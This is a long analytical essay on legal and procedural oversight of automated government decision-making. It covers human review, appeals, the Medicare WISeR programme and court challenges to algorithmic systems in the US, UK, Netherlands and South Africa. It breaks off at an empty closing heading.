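Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The act lets organisations automate more decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and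 contest the result, and provide human intervention.

The new wording should cover an official who approves everything without looking, but it does not specify how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs. Courts can disagree about whether human review was sufficient, as they did in a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account that specialists had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the appeal court described the human involvement as little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that the reviewers were qualified or had spoken to the drivers. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in 2026 in another case about nominal review, but the 2023 judgment is the firmer guide because companies can challenge such fines in court.

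Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and override or stop it. The organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The listed high-risk uses include many in benefits, policing and migration, and the EU has postponed the duties for them until 2 December 2027.

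For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately, although legislators can exempt police and border agencies. Edakoth and colleagues tested volunteers, who accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches. If two such people made independent mistakes, they would both accept only 4.4 per cent (0.21 × 0.21). But they would be looking at the same two photographs, and photographs that fool one person will probably fool another, so the real figure could be much closer to 21 per cent.

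### A prison sentence and a secret formula

The best-known American ruling, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerns a criminal sentence. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after police connected his car to a shooting in Wisconsin. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

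The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. A judge may consider a score, but not as the deciding factor in whether to send someone to prison. The court also required written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many people from ethnic minorities as high-risk.

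Loomis could therefore look for an error in his own case, such as a conviction that was not his, but he could not examine the weights used to calculate his score. The warnings did not make up for this, because a judge who learns that a score may exaggerate the risk for Black defendants by an unknown amount cannot tell how much to subtract from the score in front of her.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

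*Loomis* is one of the 41 policies Green surveyed, which include laws, official guidance and documents about American risk scores. He sorted them by what they require of the human.

| Approach | Policies |
|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 |
| Emphasise that officials keep their discretion | 14 |
| Require meaningful human input | 7 |

Green deliberately included ten documents about disputed risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare, and all ten fall in the second group, the policies that rely mainly on discretion. Only four of the other 31 policies belong to that group. The survey is therefore a better guide to the kinds of oversight policy than to how common each kind is.

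Green first finds that the evidence does not support any of the three approaches. Agencies can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, and people with discretion to override algorithms tend to do so in the wrong cases. Policies that ask for meaningful human input do not define it, though they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other evidence. Green thinks these conditions are either very hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions.

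The experiments and field studies support much of Green's argument, but they leave more room for human review than he does. As Green acknowledges, call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores when they had their own access to a family's records. A rule that gave every reviewer independent evidence would have better support than one that only told reviewers to use their judgment.

Green also finds that oversight policies can make a bad system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to junior staff. Allegheny County, for example, told the public that its tool had few if any unintended harmful effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Such statements show that agencies use human review to defend their software, but it would be hard to measure how many agencies would have dropped a system if they could not have promised a human reviewer. Green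 wants agencies to justify the whole arrangement, including the reviewer, before they use it.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a different explanation for the failures. They argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. She might be there to correct errors, slow the process down, show respect for the person affected or take responsibility if something goes wrong. These jobs need different working conditions. An official needs time and evidence to correct errors, but she can take responsibility just by signing her name. If an agency expects her to correct errors without giving her time and evidence, she will be blamed for mistakes she had no real chance to find.

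### Could appeals make decisions worse?

Huq doubts that human review helps, even when the reviewer is conscientious. A reviewer can reverse right decisions as well as wrong ones, and he cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they departed from a risk tool. He also notes that American federal judges gained more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, which are simple rules that work rather like an algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial gaps did too.

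Huq thinks that limiting appeals to people who lost does not solve the problem. Catherine Taylor, who was wrongly refused housing assistance, would appeal, but so would an imaginary "Elizabeth Taylor" who was rightly refused, and a reviewer may be unable to tell which refusal was wrong. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case.

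Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. Two hundred of the wrongly refused appeal, as do 450 of the correctly refused. The table compares two tribunals that might hear these appeals.

| | Careful tribunal | Careless tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed | 160 | 80 |
| Right refusals reversed | 45 | 125 |
| Appeals won | 205 of 650 | 205 of 650 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 885 | 1,045 |

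Both tribunals allow about 32 per cent of appeals, but the first, more careful one reduces the number of wrong decisions, while the second increases it. As with overrides, appeals reduce errors only if more than half of the successful ones deserved to succeed. Even the first tribunal leaves most errors uncorrected, because 800 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused never appealed.

Huq's evidence comes mostly from predictions about crime, where a reviewer must guess what somebody will do and often has little new information. Many benefit appeals concern facts that already exist, such as last year's earnings or where someone lives. A payslip or a letter from a hostel manager can give the reviewer information that the first decision lacked. His argument that new facts rarely matter under a fixed legal rule is also weaker in benefit appeals, because a program can apply the correct income limit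 to an inaccurate earnings figure.

### Who appeals, and how often they win

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about how often the government's disability decisions were wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which cases they counted. The high figure covered only people who had lost an internal reconsideration and appealed again, while the low one covered all decisions. Neither figure was an error rate, because nobody had checked the cases of people who did not appeal.

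Better evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of the government's own health insurance. These plans often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before treating a patient. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten.

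Most appeals can succeed even when most refusals are correct. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of refusals that large insurers had made during one week in 2019, and estimated in 2022 that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Combined with the appeal figures, this means that 1,000 refusals would include about 130 wrong ones and lead to 117 appeals, of which 96 would succeed. If people had appealed at random, about 15 of the 117 appeals would have been against wrong refusals.

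The comparison is rough because the years and methods differ, but it leaves two main explanations. People with good cases may have been much more likely to appeal, contrary to what Huq expects. Or insurers may have changed many decisions that were reasonable at first, perhaps because the doctor sent a missing document or because giving in was easier than arguing. Appeal records alone cannot show how much each contributed. An agency could find out by asking independent reviewers to assess a random sample of successful appeals, unsuccessful appeals and unchallenged refusals.

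Huq's prediction about money and knowledge has more support. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, officials use statistical models to value homes for property tax, and owners can appeal the valuations. Avenancio-León and Howard found in *The Assessment Gap* (2022) that Black and Hispanic owners there were less likely than white owners to appeal, less likely to win, and typically got smaller reductions when they won. Appeals therefore widened a racial gap in tax bills that the valuations had already created.

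People also seem more likely to win an appeal when they have help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2017 that disability claimants with a representative won their hearings at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Representatives may choose stronger cases, which would explain part of the difference.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

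The US government has extended prior authorisation, using AI, to more of the Medicare insurance it runs itself. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Private companies review requests for selected treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, set out the rules in advance in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A company may use software alone to approve a request, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a legal briefing, quotes a similar commitment from the agency's website, which says that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations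 against payment.

Requiring a human only for refusals makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful automated refusals. But because the clinician does not see the approved requests, she would not notice if the software approved injections for one kind of patient and sent her similar requests from another. The clinician must have expertise, but the rules do not specify how long she must spend on a case or whether she should form a view before seeing the software's recommendation.

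The company that employs her also receives, for each refusal, a share of what Medicare would typically have spent on the treatment. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports that this share can reach 25 per cent. It also reports that the agency's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

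CMS included several protections against this. According to CMS, a company earns nothing from a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. A Q&A published by Warren County, New Jersey, adds that CMS audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate ones and can remove a company that makes too many inaccurate decisions. The companies also bear the cost of reviewing resubmitted requests.

Losing payment after an appeal is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. Suppose a company would earn $200 from a refusal that stands. If doctors challenged WISeR refusals as rarely as they challenge those of Medicare Advantage plans, and won as often, about 90 per cent of refusals would stand and the company would earn an average of about $181 per refusal. Doctors may challenge WISeR refusals more often, because they can resubmit a request without limit and ask to speak to another clinician. The audits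 matter more, since they can cover refusals that nobody challenged.

A formal appeal is harder to obtain than a resubmission. Only a refused claim can be appealed, so after a request is refused, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment, submit the bill and have Medicare reject it. A patient who can risk the bill gets both the treatment and a right of appeal, while one who cannot has to keep asking for permission. Huq predicted this kind of inequality, which results from the order of the steps.

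The programme also had trouble with notice. Careful review is of little use to a patient who never receives the decision or the reasons for it. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the companies in early 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no letters, and some letters from the Washington company were blank or incomplete.

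Accounts of the effect on patients vary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says the records show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients (Cohen 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. He cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which treatments that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Doctors quoted in Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* describe patients waiting in pain and appeals that take weeks.

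HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports an official estimate that only 62 per cent of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. The Texas company says it uses its technology only to approve care, which is consistent with the estimate because a clinician may have made every refusal. The figure does not show how many refusals were wrong, since CMS chose treatments it suspected doctors of overusing and some requests may have lacked documents.

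Congress had little chance to examine the programme before it began. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching the programme to Congress before it took effect, because the notice substantially affected the rights of patients and doctors. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance.

### What a hearing is for

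Defenders of procedure argue that it improves accuracy, but also that the state treats people with more respect when it gives reasons and listens to the answer, even if the result stays the same. Huq is sceptical, arguing that a criminal court can baffle an untrained defendant as much as an algorithm can, and that a rushed hearing before a hostile official may be more humiliating than an impersonal calculation. The wish for human involvement may also fade as people get used to machines.

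He has a point about human officials. The Dutch fraud team that assumed four in five parents were cheating did not treat them with dignity, and some of those parents might have preferred a fair computer. But his argument is stronger against a right to a human decision than against a right to know the reasons and reply. Even if Ruth doesn't mind that software chose her file, she has good reason to object if nobody tells her why she is under suspicion, or if the person she complains to has no power to clear her.

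Some decisions also require judgment that a prediction cannot supply. Green, drawing on work by the computer scientist Reuben Binns, accepts that people may not need a general right to a human decision but argues that ethical questions about an individual's circumstances need human judgment. A judge faces such a question when deciding whether youth should count in a defendant's favour, but an official checking whether somebody earned £1,200 or £2,100 does not.

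Researchers have also studied whether being heard changes how people behave. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, found that people who thought an official had treated them fairly were more willing to obey the law later, even when they lost. Huq notes that later researchers have challenged the evidence. If Tyler is right, a pleasant hearing could lead people to accept a wrong decision that they ought to appeal.

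The practical defence of procedure is stronger. Appeals correct errors in individual cases for some of the people who use them, as the tribunal did for Ruth, and even an agency that audits its model every year will enter a few incomes wrongly. Huq would rather spend the money on improving the system, but he accepts that individual review might help diagnose faults in it. An agency can also reduce the unfairness he describes by helping people appeal, continuing their payments during the appeal, or reviewing some refusals without waiting for a complaint.

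Complaints can also provide the first evidence of a pattern. CMS wrote to the Washington company after several doctors and hospitals complained, and its letter mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions". Doctors are well placed to notice such patterns because they submit many requests. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that one patient's wife told More Perfect Union, a campaigning media group, that his pain clinic had reported a 100 per cent refusal rate for his treatment. That claim is second-hand and comes from one clinic, but a regulator could check it quickly by counting the company's decisions.

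An agency can make this less dependent on luck by recording why each successful appellant won. When Michigan tallied its reasons for overturning staff's fraud findings, averaged wages were by far the most common. A similar tally of appeals might have exposed the problem years earlier, if judges had given reasons instead of dismissing so many cases. In Ruth's agency, 120 successful appeals about missing tenancy agreements would show an analyst where to check, though not how many hostel residents the model had wrongly flagged. Someone would need the authority to order that check, since Centrelink kept using income averaging even after losing case after case over it.

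## Systemic litigation: challenges to whole systems

Each ruling against Centrelink settled only one person's debt. Huq argues in *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* that the way Americans enforce their constitutional rights has the same weakness. They mostly sue separately over what the state did to one person, but the harm from machine learning comes from choices about the whole system. He wants regulation before an agency uses a system and group lawsuits afterwards, and thinks both are needed to complement each other.

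*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), a law review article, points out that a group can also prove harm that none of its members could prove alone. Suppose Ruth's agency sends 2,000 honest hostel residents for investigation in a year, and experts establish that a sound model would have sent 1,500 of them. The fault delayed 500 people's loans, but nobody can say which 500, so each of the 2,000 has a one-in-four chance of being among them. A court that asked whether the fault had probably caused each person's delay would dismiss all 2,000 claims, despite knowing that 500 were valid. In a group claim, the court could value each of the 500 delays at £100, order the agency to pay £50,000 and give each of the 2,000 people £25.

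### What claimants can get from a court

Claimants need standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to bring it to court. In the United States, someone who has been harmed can ask to represent a class of people in the same position. In Idaho, for example, sixteen disabled people sued on behalf of about 3,600. English courts also let charities sue in the public interest, as the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants did over the visa streaming tool.

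The claimants can then try to find out how the system works. American litigants can demand documents and question officials under oath before a trial. A lawyer for the Idaho claimants told Courthouse News that the state had refused to show its formula to anyone until they sued. English judicial review is more restrictive. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that judges rarely order disclosure and instead rely on the public body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully, even those that harm its case.

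Someone with technical training must also analyse the material, which usually costs more than one person's benefits are worth. The Idaho court awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 in fees for four years of work, or about $111 for each person in the programme. If the claimants win, the court can order the agency to change how it treats everyone, whereas the tribunal that believed Ruth could only order the agency to pay her.

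### The records behind Idaho's care budgets

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in institutions. In 2011 it sent participants letters that cut their yearly budgets without properly explaining why. Participants sued, and the early rulings in *K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned the letters. On appeal, the state argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The state lost and had to restore the old budgets until it could send adequate letters. This protected people's care but did not change the formula used to calculate their budgets.

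The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) examined the formula that software used to convert assessment answers into dollar amounts. An assessor recorded the answers, which covered needs such as help with using the toilet. For one woman, the formula started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making other adjustments. A reviewer could check her age but could not tell from her file whether $3,190.68 was the right amount to subtract for it.

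The state had built the formula from past records, and its own analyst described under oath how bad they were. It began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had an identity number that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The state eventually loaded 998 records, and its software could use 733 of them, about a fifth of the original number. (The judge said that 66 per cent went unused, which fits the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard.)

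The state replied that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant. That would be reasonable if the other records had gone missing at random, but a change in record-keeping had left one region substantially under-represented. The state also pointed out that the average participant spent less than her budget but, as the judge observed, hundreds of other people could still have too little. The state's staff estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to between 10 and 15 per cent of participants, or 360 to 540 people, but the state had never checked the actual number.

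Officials used to reconsider the formula's budgets for some participants, and they raised 62 per cent of those budgets. This figure probably overstates the formula's error rate, because people with the worst budgets had the most reason to ask for reconsideration. It was still a strong reason to examine the formula, but the state abolished the reconsideration step instead.

The judge applied the *Mathews* test to the appeal process and found it inadequate. He also held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He did not decide how to fix the formula, because the two sides' experts disagreed and resolving this would have required an expensive hearing. Instead, he ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. An official had testified that the state stopped testing and improving the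 formula during the lawsuit on legal advice.

### Software that changed the rules

In 2016 Arkansas began using software instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The software sorted people into groups and gave each group a number of hours. Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people whose care had been cut, discovered that a contractor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The mistake affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

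A federal court held that the state's letters to these people had not explained the cuts well enough, but the state could comply by writing better letters. A second case, in state court, stopped the software. The lawyers argued that Arkansas had not properly told the public that it was replacing the nurses' judgment with a formula, and in 2018 a judge struck down the rule that had introduced it. Citron had warned that agencies could use code to make policy without public comment, and the court could rule on that objection without judging the formula. Arkansas could therefore lawfully have brought back the same formula after inviting comments, but it moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

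Tennessee paid contractors more than $400 million for Medicaid software that had to apply many different rules about who qualifies for health cover. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had unlawfully ended people's cover without considering every category they might qualify under. Some of the claimants had got their cover back after lawyers intervened, but the judge said that this should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering".

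An official reviewing one of these terminations could have found the mistake by comparing the person's circumstances with the Medicaid rules, but would have had more trouble explaining it. A person could lose coverage because of missing data, a wrongly recorded household or a category that the software had skipped. The claimants' lawyers could compare dozens of case histories and question the people who ran the system.

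### Formulas that stay secret

From 2011–12 to 2015–16, Houston's schools rated teachers partly on a score for how much their pupils' test results had improved. According to Education Week (2017), teachers could lose their jobs because of their ratings, but neither they nor the district could see how a private company had calculated the scores. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), a federal court described a tension between the company's understandable wish for secrecy and the teachers' right to due process.

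A teacher could not have verified her score even with her own complete file. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley reviews the court decision slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces a passage in which the judge explained that one teacher's wrong score could change the scores of every other teacher in the district. In a far simpler version of the calculation, suppose four classes gain 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and each teacher's score is her class's gain minus the average of 5. The second teacher scores −1. If somebody typed 8 for the last class when the true gain was 4, the average should have been 4 and the second teacher's score should have been 0. She looks below average because of a mistake in a colleague's records.

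The judge let the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go to trial and rejected their other claims. He reasoned that if a secret formula was incompatible with due process, a court should stop the district from using it for dismissals and let the company keep its secret. The district then settled. The main term bars it from dismissing a teacher over a score she cannot independently test or challenge, according to a union announcement reprinted in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The district also agreed to pay $237,000 towards legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the scores were accurate, or whether they were unfair to teachers whose pupils were still learning English.

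In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that combined records from several Dutch public bodies to flag addresses where residents might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups had argued that the system violated the right to private life. The government refused to reveal the risk model, saying that people could use it to avoid detection. The court said that nobody could check whether the system was working fairly without seeing the model, and ruled that the law was not transparent enough to justify the intrusion on private life. It noted a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, but did not find that discrimination had occurred.

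The claimants therefore won without having to prove that the model was wrong. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

British claimants have had less success challenging secrecy, as in the dispute over the Home Office's sham-marriage criteria. Sinclair reports that nobody has yet won a British court case by relying on the data protection rights to have an automated decision explained or not to be subject to one.

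### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with little or no income. Under rules introduced in 2022, they could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that any bank deposit could count as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated that the grant was meant for about 18.3 million people. Changes in the income limit caused some of the fall, so it does not measure the software's errors.

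The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. According to the institute, they supported their case with sworn statements from 79 applicants. One applicant's bank statement could show that a loan was not income, and many similar statements together made it hard for the government to blame isolated mistakes.

The claimants put the error rate in the databases at 33 per cent and the rejection rate for internal appeals at 99 per cent (Roberts, 2026). These figures come from one side of the case, but they make sense if the appeal mostly repeats the first check, because an outdated database will produce the same error twice. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down the rules behind the automated checks and the online-only applications. The law firm Fasken's summary, *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules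 unconstitutional* (2025), adds that the government must let people submit new evidence on appeal.

The court also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed, warning that the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Paying the current amount to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion, so much of that estimate must come from a larger grant or a higher income limit. The case challenged both the faulty checks and how generous the grant was, which made it easier for the government to argue that the judge had taken over its budget. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The government has postponed its plans for permanent income support until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support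 Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

### A human check on biased software

In *Bridges*, the judges had to consider whether a human check excused the police from investigating their software for bias. South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in public and compare them with a watchlist. An officer reviewed each possible match, and police approached the person only if the officer agreed with it. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after passing near the cameras while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest.

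British public bodies have an equality duty to give due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A lower court found in 2019 that the force had met this duty. It saw no firm evidence that the software was biased, and it regarded the officer's check as an important fail-safe. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It pointed out that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify faces. More fundamentally, it held that the duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions. The force had to make reasonable enquiries about bias, and an officer's rejection of a wrong match did not count as such an enquiry.

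A numerical example supports the court's reasoning. Suppose the cameras scan equal numbers of Black and white people, and the software produces 50 false matches for the Black group and 10 for the white group. If officers reject 80 per cent of the false matches in each group, they wrongly stop ten Black people and two white people. The check prevents 48 wrongful stops, but a Black person is still five times as likely as a white person to be wrongly stopped.

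The Court of Appeal also held that the force's rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras, and that the force had assessed the privacy risks inadequately. It did not find that the software was biased or ban face recognition, so the force could correct all of these failings and continue using the technology. A public body that tests its software, finds a bias and seriously considers it may even satisfy the equality duty without removing the bias, though somebody harmed by it could still sue for discrimination.

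The ruling encouraged testing. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the live face-recognition software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It reported in 2023 that the software produced more false matches for Black people at low thresholds, but that the differences were not statistically significant at stricter ones.

### Whether English judges can review a system

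Bridges's lawyers could show from the force's own evidence that it had not investigated bias. It is harder to persuade an English court that a system makes too many unfair decisions. Some judges have been willing to consider such arguments, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal struck down a timetable for detained asylum seekers' appeals because it was too fast to be fair. Gontarz (2023), in *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making*, explains that this kind of review attracts scholars of automation because it examines the design choices that lead to errors.

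In 2021 the Supreme Court took a narrower approach in a case called *A*. It said courts should ask whether officials can operate a policy lawfully, or whether its requirements will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. It warned that judges are not well equipped to decide from statistics whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. Sales, who co-wrote the judgment, repeats the warning in his lecture.

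The test in *A* works better for fixed rules than for learned models. If a program applies an income limit that the statute does not contain, a judge can see that it will produce unlawful refusals. But if a learned model wrongly flags one group more often than another, officials can still treat every flagged person lawfully by checking the facts and clearing the honest ones. The evidence of the model's fault is statistical, and the court has discouraged statistical arguments. Discrimination law lets claimants compare groups, but they need the agency's data.

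Fixed rules can also divide the courts. Universal Credit software counts the wages a claimant receives in each monthly period. In *Johnson* (2020), four single mothers sometimes received two months' wages in one period because their payday fell on a weekend or holiday. The software treated them as if their income had doubled, and the Court of Appeal held that refusing to fix the problem was irrational. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), a woman worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which would have exempted her from a cap on benefits if her employer had paid her monthly, but it paid her every four weeks. Four weeks' pay is about 92 per cent of a month's, so in 11 periods out of 12 the software treated her as earning too little for the exemption.

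The Court of Appeal ruled against her. Sinclair quotes its comment on the "extraordinary complexity" of designing a system like Universal Credit, which involves practical and political choices that a court is not equipped to judge. The fault in *Pantellerisco* was visible from a few payslips, and judges who hesitated to correct it would probably be even more reluctant to rule on a model's training data.

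Sales suggests several ways for courts to adapt. Judges could hear more expert witnesses and let lawyers cross-examine them. They could protect trade secrets by letting only named people see the code. They could also extend the usual three-month deadline for bringing a claim, since people may need longer than that to learn how an opaque system works. The court that hears judicial reviews has no formal procedure for combining claims about the same algorithm, so Sales proposes that it pick pilot cases.

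His most useful suggestion concerns the burden of proof. He thinks a court could require the public body to explain how its system works and what results it produces when there are signs of a systemic fault, because that body has the records. This would bring English courts closer to the SyRI judgment. But claimants would still have to find those signs, and Ruth could not find them from a letter that does not mention a model.

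Gontarz would give courts a smaller role. He concludes that Polish administrative courts have no power to evaluate policymaking and should instead review the decisions of an expert body that supervises automated systems. Sales mentions a similar possibility, an "algorithm commission" to which courts could refer technical questions. Either body could investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. This matters because, according to Sinclair, very few people in Britain have challenged automated decisions in court, even though such decisions are common.

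### After the claimants win

Even successful cases often take years, and most are decided on grounds other than the quality of the model.

| System | Case filed | Main ruling | Why the court ruled against the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | 2012 | 2016 | Unreliable formula and inadequate appeals |
| Houston teacher scores | 2014 | 2017 | No final ruling, because the district settled |
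| Arkansas home care (state case) | 2017 | 2018 | Public not properly told about the formula |
| SyRI | 2018 | 2020 | Too little transparency for such an intrusion |
| South Wales face recognition | 2018 | 2020 | No proper enquiry into bias, and unclear rules |
| Tennessee Medicaid | 2020 | 2024 | Cover ended without considering every category |
| South African grant | 2023 | 2025 (under appeal) | Unfair checks and barriers to applying |

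Only the Idaho ruling depended on the data behind a statistical model. The Home Office withdrew its visa tool before a judge could rule on it, as Houston did with its teacher scores. Quick settlements help the people involved, but they give other agencies with similar software no ruling to follow. The Michigan and Robodebt settlements at least repaid many of the people harmed.

Judges who find a system unlawful must also decide what to do about its past decisions. Sales says courts may need to give an authority time to correct a system that generally works, rather than making it scrap the system at once. That could prevent chaos, but people would still need protection from the system's faults in the meantime.

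Idaho's experience shows how long that can take. After the 2016 ruling, the state settled and agreed to develop a new budget tool, with a target date of 2019. Until it was ready, participants could go back to their old budgets if those were higher. The state chose an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the user's manual. A judge ruled that withholding the manual from people throughout their appeals was incompatible with due process, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that she suggested giving participants independent assessors who had access to the manual, or choosing a more transparent tool. The publisher, whose assessment 20 other states used, stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

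In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. The judge called the question close because the state had made serious efforts, but it had postponed the new assessment without asking the court for more time. Federal funding conditions would have required the state to run the old and new assessments side by side. A paper published by the Idaho Legislature (2026) instead emphasises that the claimants' lawyers raised new objections shortly before the planned launch.

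In 2024 the court appointed an outside expert to help the two sides choose another tool. By November 2025 Idaho still did not have a fair new system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2026 lawmakers proposed cutting payments to care providers by $21.8 million. News From The States reports that some lawmakers justified the cut by saying earlier increases had been partly meant for the budget tool that never arrived.

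## Front-end reform: justification, testing and audit

Idaho first sent letters cutting people's care budgets about five years before a court ordered the state to plan regular tests of its budget formula. Front-end reform would require such tests from the start, whether or not anyone sues.

Lawsuits are weakest against software that only chooses whom to investigate. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, explain why under American law. A person generally cannot challenge an agency's decision to pursue her until the agency has finished. If it clears her, the courts do not count the cost of defending herself as an injury. If it finds a real violation, a court may treat a flaw in how it picked her as harmless error. A judge is unlikely to examine the software in either case.

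### A standard for the machine

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. He leaves open what else due process, privacy and equality would require.

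An auditor would have to measure the quality of the training data and the model's performance. To judge the data, she could find out how officials chose the cases they checked, count the records the agency discarded, and ask an independent team to decide a few hundred old cases again. To judge performance, she could run the model on new cases with known answers and compare, across groups, how many honest people it flagged, how many wrongful claims it missed, and whether its scores matched the results.

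She would also need a pass mark, but no agreed standard limits how many honest claimants a benefit-fraud model may stop. An industry standard is little help if the whole industry predicts the wrong thing. Separately from his definition, Huq says that machine learning is unsuitable where nobody has a sound measure of the result that matters. Critics make this complaint about criminal risk scores, because nobody can directly measure a person's propensity for violence.

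Huq wants courts to enforce the right. Ruth could then sue the agency for building its model badly, even if the official who refused her had followed every rule. But she would first have to learn that the model existed and then obtain its records, probably through court-ordered disclosure. One of Huq's objections to relying on individual rights is that people may not press them. His alternative has the same weakness unless a regulator or a group can also enforce it.

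### Evidence and public approval before use

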